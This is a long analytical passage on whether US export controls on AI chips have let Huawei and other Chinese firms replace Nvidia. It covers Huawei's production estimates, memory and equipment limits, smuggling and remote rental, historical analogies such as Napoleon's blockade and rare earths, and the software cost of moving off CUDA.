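The main limit on Huawei's output is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch estimates that only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 430,000 use South Korean memory, some from a stockpile and some smuggled in during 2025, and 80,000 more use smuggled memory. The remaining 750,000 use slower memory that Chinese companies can make but that suits fewer tasks. Chinese firms had bought more than 10 million units of foreign high-bandwidth memory before Washington restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch expects them to use up that stockpile this year.

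China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is expanding quickly. The consultancy SemiAnalysis, whose figures Epoch uses, expects it to start 100,000 silicon wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory in 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Even so, if Huawei relied on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, it would make only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output.

Chipmaking equipment is the other constraint. Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the process Taiwan's TSMC will use for Nvidia's Rubin chips. SMIC also appears to have trouble with yield, the proportion of chips that work. Larger pieces of silicon are more likely to contain defects, so yield falls steeply with size. Epoch thinks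 this is why Huawei built its new Ascend 950 from two pieces of about 400 square millimetres each, where the previous model used two of about 665.

McGuire showed how these losses combine in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a 2025 interview. He supposed that 30% of the chips on each wafer work, that 75% of those survive packaging, and that Huawei gives half of its advanced capacity to AI chips and the rest to phones and other products. Multiplying these gives 11%, so about one in nine of the chips the wafers could hold becomes a finished AI chip. On those assumptions, he calculated that Huawei would need 11 million wafers to match Nvidia's output in 2027, while TSMC makes about 17 million a year for all its customers. McGuire chose the percentages for illustration, and SMIC's true yields are not public.

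Huawei's output should be compared with what Nvidia would have sold in China. Comparing it with Nvidia's worldwide output understates backfill, because Nvidia would never have sold all its chips there. Before the controls, China provided 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The same share of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 4.6 to 5.8 million H100-equivalents. Huang's figure of $50 billion for the Chinese market, taken as annual sales, gives a smaller estimate of about 3.1 million. That sum would buy 1.25 million of Nvidia's B300 chips at about $40,000 each, the price Epoch assumes, and Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, rate a B300 at about 2.5 H100s.

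Four of Huawei's Chinese competitors together shipped about two thirds as many accelerators as Huawei did in the first half of 2026, according to IDC. If their chips were as powerful as Huawei's, which is probably a generous assumption, Chinese companies would make about 1.5 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

| Assumed Nvidia sales to China in 2026 without controls | H100-equivalents | Huawei's output as a share | All Chinese output as a share |
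|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of Nvidia's output | 5.8 million | 15% | 26% |
| 20% of Nvidia's output | 4.6 million | 19% | 32% |
| $50 billion of B300 chips | 3.1 million | 28% | 47% |

These shares are upper limits on how much of the missing compute Chinese chips replaced, because they count every Chinese chip as a replacement for an Nvidia chip. China was already promoting its own chipmakers, so they would have sold some of these chips even without American controls. So even on the most favourable assumptions, Chinese factories replaced less than half of the missing compute in 2026, and the true figure may be well under a quarter.

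The ceiling could be much higher by 2030. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, which is 12–18% of its median estimate for Nvidia's output in 2028. If Nvidia would have sold 20–25% of its output to China, Huawei could replace between half and nine tenths of those sales, measured at Nvidia's 2028 volume. Epoch itself presents its calculation as evidence that Huawei won't catch up. Nvidia will presumably make more in 2030 than in 2028, which would lower the share Huawei could replace.

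### McGuire's estimate and the case against it

McGuire published his estimate in December 2025, as the Trump administration was preparing to allow H200 sales. In his median case, Huawei makes 1 million AI chips in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, which amounts to under 3% of Nvidia's compute in the first year and about 1% in the second. In an aggressive case with twice as many chips, the shares are 4% and 2%. He calculated that exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute that year than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

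He seems to have underestimated the number of chips. Epoch's estimate of 800,000 for 2025 matches his aggressive case, which he had described as double the highest public estimates, and its 2026 estimate falls halfway between his two cases. His compute figures have held up better, since Epoch's share of just under 4% is close to his aggressive case. Other estimates are lower. In June 2026 testimony, David Feith cited the Institute for Progress's forecast that Huawei would produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI compute as the United States in 2026.

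Liao argues in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment* that Huang's warnings deserve more weight because Huawei can compensate for weak chips by linking many of them into one large system. Epoch agrees that Huawei is most competitive in such systems. Huawei's next system connects up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks, although communication between distant chips is slower. Better systems let Huawei get more out of its chips but don't increase its chip supply. McGuire calculated that, even in his aggressive case, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 of its 384-chip systems by 2027, while Nvidia would build almost 300,000 comparable racks.

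A better objection is that measures of processing power suit training more than running finished models for customers, which often depends more on the speed of the memory, or bandwidth. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has half the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B300 and, by Epoch's guess, about half the price, so the two may offer the same bandwidth per dollar. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run some popular models and are beginning to train others. Chinese companies that mainly serve existing models may therefore be less short of useful capacity than the H100-equivalents suggest. There is still a shortage, however, because the chips Huawei can make with Chinese high-bandwidth memory come to only 1.4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, measured by bandwidth.

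CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* argues instead that Chinese firms can manage with products that are "nearly as good" and use the revenue to fund further progress. Its main example is DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which roughly matched leading American models with fewer resources. If Chinese developers can manage with less compute, McGuire could be right about the supply and still overestimate what the control achieves. But McGuire notes that DeepSeek itself has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint.

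In August 2025 a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American limits on compute, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei sells the alternative chips, so it has an obvious interest in making this claim, and DeepSeek's experience suggests otherwise. Epoch reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from the company's engineers, failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia.

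### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Buyers can also get restricted Nvidia chips through other countries. According to CSIS, three men bought $390 million of servers containing banned Nvidia processors from Dell and Supermicro in 2024 and shipped them to Malaysia. Singapore charged them with obtaining the servers under false pretences. The Information has since reported a set of Nvidia chip sales to China worth more than $7 billion, which it connects to Huang's ties with an executive at a Singapore data-centre company. At $40,000 a chip, that is 175,000 chips, or about 440,000 H100-equivalents. This is half of what Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026, though the sales may have been spread over several years.

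That company is Megaspeed, which investigators also suspect of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026). Renting chips remotely was a legal way around export limits until 19 November 2026, when a BIS rule took effect. Data centres that use advanced American chips now need a licence to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

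*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the consultancy Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute that Chinese firms can use, wherever it is. It forecasts that in 2027, strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, together with an end to H200 licences, would widen the American lead from 6 times to 12 times. If the American total stays about the same, this implies that smuggled, rented and licensed American chips would otherwise supply roughly half of Chinese firms' compute.

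Rhodium's projections for 2030 under strict enforcement depend mostly on how fast Chinese factories expand. The United States leads by a factor of 17 if they expand slowly and 5 if quickly. The Institute for Progress had projected a ratio of 31 for 2026, but it counted only newly acquired chips and assumed a complete export ban with no smuggling.

Smuggling and renting weaken a control, but they do not support the ceding-markets argument, because Nvidia still makes the sale and Huawei gains neither the revenue nor the experience. A government can also respond to leaks by enforcing the rule better, but that would not stop a foreign factory from making its own chips. Closing one route may only send buyers to another, though. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned in May that restricting only rentals abroad would encourage Chinese companies to rent from data centres inside the United States. The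 November rule leaves much of that route open.

### What the data centres show

China has the electricity to run data centres as large as the biggest American ones, so if it had plenty of accelerators from any source, some of its data centres should rival them. Cottier and Bye, of Epoch AI, tested this in November 2026 on Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China. They estimated the campus's power from satellite images of its cooling equipment, and judged that three of the four buildings that could house AI chips were running. They put the operating chips at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

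This is a weaker check on Huawei's production than it first appears, because Cottier and Bye used Epoch's own estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were inside. Only the power figure comes from the images. The comparison is also between single sites, and China could have many mid-sized ones. Horinger's two likely rivals in China, Huawei's site at Wuhu and one run by the company VNET, match or slightly exceed it, so none of the Chinese sites the researchers found comes near Colossus 2. Site size matters most for training, which works best with all the chips in one place.

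### Two cases after the fact

In a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani and colleagues used a database of supplier relationships to compare Chinese companies that BIS had put on its restricted lists with similar unlisted ones. After they were listed, the companies lost American suppliers and added Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Non-American firms that already sold to them gained revenue, especially those in countries allied with the United States. ASML, for instance, sold chipmaking machines to listed Chinese firms for years before the Dutch government restricted those exports.

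This is good evidence that buyers look for replacements and find some. But the study counts supplier relationships without measuring the quality or quantity of the new goods, so a company that replaces one large American supplier with one small Chinese supplier has the same count as before. Foreign suppliers' revenue gains are more direct evidence of replacement, but the economists did not express them as a share of the lost American sales, so the gains don't provide a figure for backfill. The American suppliers did not find new customers to make up for the lost ones.

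Japan's controls on South Korea show more clearly how much capacity matters. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan began to require individual licences for sales to South Korea of three materials used to make chips and displays: hydrogen fluoride, which cleans and etches silicon; photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that carries a chip's pattern; and fluorinated polyimide, a film for screens. Japan continued to grant licences, so the requirement was more a threat and a delay than a ban. Japan withdrew it in March 2023.

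South Korean trade figures show that between 2018 and 2022, Japan's share of the country's imports fell from about 42% to 8% for hydrogen fluoride, but only from about 45% to 33% for fluorinated polyimide and from about 93% to 77% for photoresist. South Korean companies such as Soulbrain already made hydrogen fluoride and could refine it further, and chipmakers could also buy it from China. Almost no companies outside Japan made photoresist for the most advanced chips. Part of the apparent shift away from Japan was to Belgium, where a joint venture of the Japanese company JSR made photoresist.

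## Whether a restriction makes the rival stronger

Chinese factories replaced less than half of the compute that was missing from China's market in 2026. That shortage hurts Chinese AI developers, but it may help Huawei, which no longer has to compete with Nvidia's best chips for every order. Huang warned about this kind of protected home market, and he could be right even if McGuire is right about the shortage. The controls strengthen Huawei if its products end up better or cheaper than they would have been without the controls. Huawei's progress since 2022 doesn't show whether they have, because it would have made some progress anyway.

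### Customers, practice and research

An import tariff makes foreign goods more expensive, so more buyers choose domestic ones. An export ban has a similar effect in the buyers' country, although a foreign government imposes it. Buyers who would have preferred Nvidia order from Huawei instead, so Huawei sells more chips or charges more for them, and it can spend the extra money on factories and engineers. Economists call this protected demand. *US Technology Companies Should Keep Operating in China* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, makes this argument when it warns that forcing American companies out would give Chinese ones greater scale.

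Shielding a rival from foreign competition raises its output only if it can expand production, which is difficult for Huawei because it is short of memory and chipmaking equipment. The restriction must also be what keeps the foreign product out. Beijing itself blocked most H200 imports in 2026, so the American rules on that chip gave Huawei little extra protection.

Learning by doing is the fall in unit cost that comes with experience of production. The usual formula is

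*c*(*Q*) = *c*₁ × *Q*^(−*b*)

where *Q* is the number of units the firm has made so far, *c*₁ is the cost of the first unit, and *b* measures how fast the firm learns. Each doubling of *Q* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). If costs fall by 20% with each doubling, *b* is about 0.32.

Suppose a chipmaker has made 1 million chips and now spends $10,000 on each. It sells 500,000 a year with a foreign competitor in the market and 1 million a year if the competitor is banned. After three years without the ban, it has made 2.5 million chips in total and its unit cost is about $7,450. With the ban, it has made 4 million and its unit cost is about $6,400, or 14% lower. But if its factories can make only 500,000 chips a year, its unit cost is about $7,450 with or without the ban.

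Induced innovation is the research and investment that happens because a restriction made the old supply scarce or costly. Chipmakers can work on a substitute for the restricted chips, which makes Huawei a stronger competitor to Nvidia. AI developers can also find ways to train their models with fewer chips, which strengthens Chinese AI without helping Huawei.

### French cotton under Napoleon's blockade

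The effects of protection are hard to study because governments may choose to protect industries that would have succeeded anyway. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2018) studies a case in which war determined which producers were protected. In late 1806 Napoleon barred British goods from the European continent. His troops enforced the ban along the French coast, so smugglers brought British cotton yarn in through other countries. The routes through Spain and the Mediterranean stayed fairly open, but the northern routes were long and unreliable. The blockade therefore protected spinners in northern France much more than those in the south.

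To measure the protection, Juhász worked out the cheapest route from London to each department, the French administrative district, before and during the wars. She counted a kilometre by sea as 0.15 kilometres by land. On this measure, the average distance rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres. She compared this change with the growth in mechanical spindles per inhabitant between 1803 and 1812 in 88 departments.

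Spindles in the French Empire increased from 380,000 to about 1.4 million, and the growth was concentrated where the route to London had lengthened most. Moving from a lightly protected department (the 25th percentile) to a heavily protected one (the 75th) raised predicted capacity by about as much as the average department had in 1812. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which depended less on trade with Britain, showed no such pattern. Each spindle the blockade had added to a department by 1812 led to about three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887.

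This is the best evidence that temporary protection can build an industry, but it compares regions. Some southern mills went bankrupt while the north expanded, so the regional differences overstate what France as a whole gained. France and Britain also put up tariffs after the wars, so the northern mills never had to compete with British yarn at free-trade prices. Juhász responds that French exports of cotton goods grew substantially after 1815, even relative to British exports.

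Unlike China, France also had access to the machines. An early spinning machine, the jenny, cost about seven weeks of a spinner's wages, and French workshops could copy it. The spinners lacked experience, and the blockade gave them time to acquire it. Until 1843, Britain prohibited the export of spinning machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Juhász thinks these bans help explain why France had about 900 jennies in 1790 when Britain had 18,000.

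Cutting France off from finished yarn strengthened its spinners, but cutting it off from machines and skilled workers seems to have held them back. The United States imposes both kinds of restriction on China. Its ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers, and its limits on chipmaking equipment and memory make it harder for Huawei to serve them. The French result therefore supports Huang's argument only to the extent that Chinese chipmakers can get around the limits on equipment and memory.

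Juhász warns against applying her result to modern policy. She told Smith (2018), in *Testing the infant-industry argument*, that multinational companies now move technology and people around the world far more easily, so a country may be able to catch up much faster. She also said the argument works only for countries behind the technological frontier, a condition that Chinese chipmakers meet.

### Rare earths after 2010

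China has itself restricted an export that other countries depended on. Rare earths are 17 metals used in magnets, catalysts and batteries, and in 2009 China mined 98% of the world's supply. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the rest of the year by 72%, and prices rose to between 10 and 45 times their earlier level. It dropped the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

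In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) studied how manufacturers that used these metals responded. They scored each industry's exposure by how much of each metal it needed and how hard that metal was to replace. They used a language model to identify patents for reducing the need for rare earths or using them more efficiently, and compared more and less exposed industries before and after 2010.

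Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed produced 7.4% more of these patents after the restriction, and its exports grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster. Chinese industries, which still had plentiful rare earths, showed no significant change in patenting or export growth. A boom in electric cars and wind turbines could also have produced some of these patents, but Alfaro and colleagues controlled for each industry's total patenting. The surge also disappeared after China lifted its quotas, which a lasting shift to green technology would not explain.

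After China's quotas raised the price of rare earths, manufacturers mostly learned to use less of them. One Korean company, Daesung Electric, patented a position sensor that needed no rare earth magnet and cited the price rise as its reason. New supply was much slower to arrive. The owner of the Mountain Pass mine in California went bankrupt, and China still does about 90% of the processing. The quotas made foreign manufacturers more competitive without creating a serious rival to China as a supplier, and in April 2025 China restricted several of the metals again.

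For AI chips, this suggests that Chinese developers may become good at using less compute well before Huawei can replace Nvidia. In the economists' model, the restriction does great harm abroad if technology stays fixed, but innovation removes almost all of the loss. That result depends on the input being hard to replace, as advanced chips probably are, because this makes it worth inventing ways to use less of it.

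The comparison with rare earths is weaker on demand, because a car needs only so much rare earth, while a developer with an efficient training method can still build a better model with more chips. American developers can also adopt any efficient method that Chinese researchers publish, and they have more compute to use it with.

### Chinese firms under American controls

CEPA, a think tank, concludes in *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* that American pressure appears to be accelerating Chinese innovation. It cites a study of controls between 2007 and 2019 on dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which follows Chinese firms up to 2013, provides the most detailed evidence on the start of that period.

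In 2006 American officials drafted export controls on 77 categories of dual-use products. They dropped 18 after reviewing each one's military use, American export sales and availability elsewhere, and the controls on the other 59 took effect in June 2007. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese firms that had imported the controlled products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. Imports of the controlled products from all countries fell by 55%, so other foreign suppliers did not make up for the lost American supply. The affected firms raised research spending by 49% and patent applications by 41%, while their sales fell by 3.4%.

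The comparison is good, but officials did not choose the 18 dropped products at random. The products they kept mattered more to the military, and in 2006 Beijing had begun a 15-year science plan that favoured strategic technologies. That plan may have prompted some of the extra research. When the economists matched firms more closely on size and earlier research, the rise in patents remained, but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant.

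They also report that patents related to the controlled goods more than quadrupled among Chinese suppliers of those goods. The increase was about 0.07 patents per firm per year, from a base of about 0.02. That is roughly 90 extra patents a year across 1,321 suppliers. They identified these suppliers from 2014 tax records, so the group may over-represent firms that became suppliers because their research had succeeded.

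Studies disagree about whether the U.S. Entity List reduces or increases innovation at the firms on it. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper, matched firms that joined the list between 2013 and 2019 with firms that were not on it but had similar patent records. The firms that joined then applied for 9.9% fewer patents, or 14% fewer when adjusted for quality. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, found the opposite, as did a conference poster, *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*. Zhang, Lee and Lou studied companies on China's stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022 and found that being put on the Entity List increased both patents and research spending.

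Han, Jiang and Mei (2026), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, help explain how patents and performance can move in different directions. They measured how separate the two countries' technologies were by how often Chinese and American patents cited each other. In their main estimates, from a 2022 presentation, a rise in separation equal to 7.4% of its average was associated with 12.4% more patents from Chinese firms a year later. It was also associated with a 0.6-percentage-point fall in return on invested capital and, after two to three years, 2.3% lower productivity. Han and colleagues interpret this as firms reinventing technology they could otherwise have imported. American firms showed no significant change.

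| Study | Chinese firms studied | Patents | Business performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of goods controlled in 2007 | Up | Sales slightly down |
| Cao and colleagues | Firms on the Entity List | Down | Not the focus |
| Zhang and colleagues | Firms on the Entity List, stock-market companies only | Up | Not the focus |
| Han and colleagues | Sanctioned firms and users of their technology | Down | Profitability down |
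| Han and colleagues | Firms whose technology the sanctioned sectors use | Up | Productivity up |

Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) also found that revenue, employment and assets fell at firms on the Entity List. The evidence on business performance is therefore more consistent than the evidence on patents. Patents are also the poorer measure, because Chinese firms have had official targets and subsidies for filing them, and a firm can file many without closing the gap with a foreign leader.

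The suppliers' gains are the strongest support for Huang's argument in this research. Cao and colleagues also found a modest rise in patents in the fields that feed into sanctioned ones, though both research groups traced these links through patent citations, not sales. Protected demand would produce this pattern, since a firm that loses its American supplier has to buy from a Chinese one.

Huawei belongs to both groups. It supplies AI developers who can't buy Nvidia's best chips, which should help it, but it is also on the Entity List and has lost access to foreign factories and memory. The studies don't show how to combine the two effects for a single firm, and all of them measure the effects of controls much narrower than those in force since 2022.

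### The Xeon ban and Sunway TaihuLight

The most popular example of a backfiring control involves supercomputers. In early 2015 the world's fastest was China's Tianhe-2, which ran on tens of thousands of Intel Xeon chips. The National University of Defense Technology, which built it, planned an upgrade with newer Intel parts. That February, BIS put the university and three supercomputing centres on the Entity List because it suspected them of helping with nuclear weapons research, and Intel could not get a licence for the upgrade.

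In June 2016 a different Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. It performed 93 quadrillion calculations a second, almost three times as many as Tianhe-2, and all its processors were Chinese designs. It kept first place for two years.

The ban did not start the programme that produced TaihuLight, though it may have brought it extra money or urgency. The machine debuted only sixteen months after the listing, and designing a new processor and building a machine with about 40,000 of them takes much longer. An earlier processor from the same family was already running a Chinese supercomputer, Sunway BlueLight, in 2011. Cao and colleagues record that Washington did not list the chip's designers or the centre in Wuxi that houses the machine until 2021. TaihuLight is therefore poor evidence of what a Chinese team can do under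 controls.

Tianhe-2 is better evidence because the ban applied directly to its builders. They designed their own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, to replace Intel's, and the upgraded machine entered the ranking in June 2018 at 61 quadrillion calculations a second. The ban led to innovation, and a Chinese product permanently replaced an American one, but the replacement took more than three years, during which the university had to keep using the old machine.

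### What China would have done anyway

The main objection to Huang's claim, which TaihuLight illustrates, is that China was already spending heavily on chips before the United States tightened its controls, so only the spending that the controls added counts against them. In 2012 Beijing chose seven "strategic emerging industries" for special support. In 2014 it set up a national semiconductor investment fund with 139 billion yuan, followed by a second fund of 204 billion in 2019 and a third of 344 billion in 2024.

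How much the controls and other later events added to the third fund depends on the assumed trend. If every fund would otherwise have been the size of the first, they added 205 billion yuan, about 60% of the third fund. If each fund would have been 47% larger than the last, as the second was, the third would have reached 300 billion anyway, and they added 44 billion, or 13%. Even this lower estimate is uncertain, because the second fund was set up in 2019, after Washington had cut off the telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and listed Huawei, so some of its growth may already have been a response to restrictions.

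A study could do better by comparing products within China, as Liu and colleagues did. It would track investment, yields and costs for restricted products and for similar products just outside the limits, starting several years before the rule. If the two groups moved together until the rule took effect and then diverged, the gap would be an estimate of the added effort. For example, high-bandwidth memory, which Washington restricted in December 2024, could be compared with ordinary server memory. Making the same comparison in South Korea would help remove the effect of the AI boom, which raised demand for high-bandwidth memory worldwide.

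Comparing controlled products with uncontrolled ones can misstate Beijing's response to the controls. If the controls led Beijing to spend more on the whole chip industry, both groups would benefit, and the gap between them would not include that part of the response. If Beijing instead moved money from uncontrolled products to controlled ones, the gap would exaggerate the response. A researcher would therefore also need the national totals.

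Two papers from 2026 bear on the same question, though neither applied a design like this to chips. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) studied open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. They counted how often developers copied software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in the weeks around four American policy decisions. Copies of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project per week among users they classed as Chinese, and by 0.012 among those they classed as American. The difference is about one extra copy of each project every eight weeks.

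The researchers inferred each user's country from the time of day, counting activity in the first 18 hours as Chinese and the rest as American. GitHub records times in UTC, so unless the researchers converted them, their Chinese group includes the European working day and the American morning. One of the four decisions was the CHIPS Act, which mainly subsidised American factories. Another came on 2 December 2024, and DeepSeek released its V3 model later that month, inside the five-week window. A popular new Chinese model would increase copying of language-model projects regardless of US policy.

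Jin and colleagues also report that Chinese research on efficient AI grew faster than American research after October 2022. Their data on these papers begin in 2022, too late to show whether the growth had started earlier. They also compared numbers of contributions, so the result could reflect the rapid growth in China's output of AI papers on all subjects. They claim only that containment and the open ecosystem are associated, which is all the evidence supports. China's national plan was already promoting open-source software in 2021.

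Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, linked 6.4 million Chinese patents to earlier scientific papers that used the same technical phrases. Chinese papers accounted for 1% of these links in 2000 and 26% in 2025, while the American share fell from 32% to 17%. China overtook the United States in 2021. China now publishes far more papers, so any phrase is more likely to turn up in a Chinese one. Chen and Esposito therefore also checked where each phrase had first appeared. Among phrases less than ten years old, the share that began in China rose from 7% to 46%.

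They did not test whether the controls caused or accelerated the change, and a trend that runs from 2000 fits the objection better than it fits Huang's argument. The trend also weakens the case for limits on scientific exchange, Chen and Esposito's main target, because such limits will slow Chinese inventors less if they rely less on American science. Chip controls withhold advanced processors, memory and manufacturing equipment, and China's growing output of scientific ideas does not show how soon its factories could produce such goods.

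## Whether lost customers come back

The "lasting loss" step of the ceding-markets argument is that customers who move to a rival stay there after the government lifts the restriction. Similarly, some advocates of selling chips to China say that customers who keep buying Nvidia's chips will stay dependent on American technology. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told CNBC that he wanted to sell China enough chips for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Both claims assume that changing suppliers is expensive. For AI chips, most of that expense is in software, and AI is reducing it.

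### Why a buyer may keep the worse product

A switching cost is what a buyer must spend or lose to move from one supplier to another. Suppose a company runs its software on chips from supplier A. Chips from supplier B would do the same work for $2 million a year less, but rewriting the software for them would cost $7 million. The company plans three years ahead, and moving would save only $6 million in that time, so it stays with A. A new company with no software to rewrite would choose B.

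Network effects have a similar result. They arise when a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it, for instance because they write software for it. W. Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, gave an example in which each adopter's payoff depends on how many people chose the same technology before:

| Earlier adopters of the same technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
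|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 |

The first person chooses A, which makes A slightly better for the next person, so everyone chooses A. Yet B would have been better after 40 adoptions, and its advantage would have kept growing. Arthur also considered buyers who prefer different products and arrive in random order. In that case, an early run of buyers who happen to like one product can decide the market permanently. Economists call this path dependence, because the outcome depends on the order of early events.

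Paul David used the QWERTY keyboard as his example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought them because typists knew QWERTY. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer reviewed this research in *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007). Suppliers who expect to keep their customers often charge them little at first and more later. Buyers who foresee this look for protection in advance, such as a second supplier. A government can do the same, and Lutnick's remark had given Beijing a reason to. According to the Financial Times, Chinese officials found the remark insulting and then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

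Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked the QWERTY story in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They noted that August Dvorak held the patent on the rival keyboard while he was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies. In a 1956 study for the US government, typists who retrained on Dvorak needed more than 25 days at four hours a day to regain their old speed. After that, they improved less with practice than typists who had stayed with QWERTY.

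Their broader objection is that lasting lock-in to an inferior technology is rarely shown. The company in the example above makes no mistake by staying with A, because moving would cost more than it saves. Lock-in is a real failure only if people could have known of a better product and moved to it for less than the gain, but did not. In a later book they found that software markets moved quickly to better products. For example, users left the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 for Microsoft's Excel within a few years, roughly in line with magazine reviews. Critics can answer that the change from DOS to Windows made most users learn a new program anyway, so Lotus lost much of its protection just as Excel arrived.

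That dispute is about whether lock-in harms buyers. The ceding-markets argument depends only on buyers staying with their supplier, and the evidence for this is better. Shane Greenstein (1993) studied the mainframe computers that US federal agencies bought in the 1970s and early 1980s. Agencies tended to buy from the company whose machines they already had, even after he allowed for other reasons why that company might have suited them. He measured which supplier they chose, so his result doesn't show how much switching would have cost.

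The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which completed an investigation of the cloud computing market in 2025, found that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year. Some of those who stayed were presumably satisfied, so the figure overstates lock-in. The law also had not cut any of these customers off from their provider.

### What a company must rewrite to leave CUDA

CUDA is the software platform programmers use to run AI on Nvidia's chips. It includes ready-made code for common AI tasks, tools for finding errors, and software that lets thousands of chips train one model together. Huawei's equivalent is CANN. Amazon, which sells its own AI chips, described CUDA in internal documents as the main obstacle to getting customers to adopt them, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达护城河告急* (2026).

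Most AI developers never write CUDA code directly, because they use PyTorch, a framework that runs on many kinds of chip. Huawei supplies an adapter that passes PyTorch's instructions to CANN. The work of switching chips is in the software beneath PyTorch. An engineer may have to replace kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The software that passes data between chips and schedules users' requests also differs. Kernels for Ascend are harder to write, because the programmer must control which data moves into the chip's fast memory and when, and must supply a separate program for the host computer.

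Running a finished model needs far fewer kernels than training one. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that most of that model's layers use 15 kernels to read a prompt and 11 to write the reply. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) counted about 100 types of operation and 206,503 kernel launches in a single training step of the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The counts are not strictly comparable, since DeepSeek had merged many small operations into a few large kernels, but they help explain why Chinese companies first moved to Huawei for running models rather than training them.

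### What moving has cost

*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Yu moved two jobs from CUDA to a machine with 16 Ascend 910 chips. One used a DeepSeek model to grade other models' answers, and the other answered questions about images. Both eventually worked correctly, but he had to make twelve changes to the source code of Huawei's version of a popular serving program. Some faults appeared only when real requests arrived, and one silently corrupted the output. He also turned off several features that would have increased speed, and added a monitor that checked the system every 30 seconds and restarted it after a crash.

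Throughput on the grading job peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests and fell with more. Yu expects to repeat much of the patching and testing with each new software version. He deliberately chose jobs that used the least mature parts of the system, and he ran them on one machine. Simpler models should be easier to move.

The Shenzhen team's results give an idea of how many extra chips switching to Ascend may require. With the published recipe for training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Ascend, the team's system initially reached 11.67% of the chips' theoretical speed. It reached 34.22% after the team reorganised how the chips shared the work and rewrote the slowest kernels. A company that used the recipe unchanged would need almost three times as many chips to train as fast, which matters a great deal when Huawei cannot make enough of them. Some of that gap isn't due to switching, because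 engineers tune new models on Nvidia chips too.

*Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026) cites one researcher's estimate that moving an established operation to Huawei's Ascend chips adds at least 50% to a project's time and expense. The best precedent for a large company is Google's change from Nvidia's chips to its own. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, that change took two to three years to produce significant results, and Google supported both systems for long afterwards. Google had ample money and no shortage of chips.

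### Code written by AI

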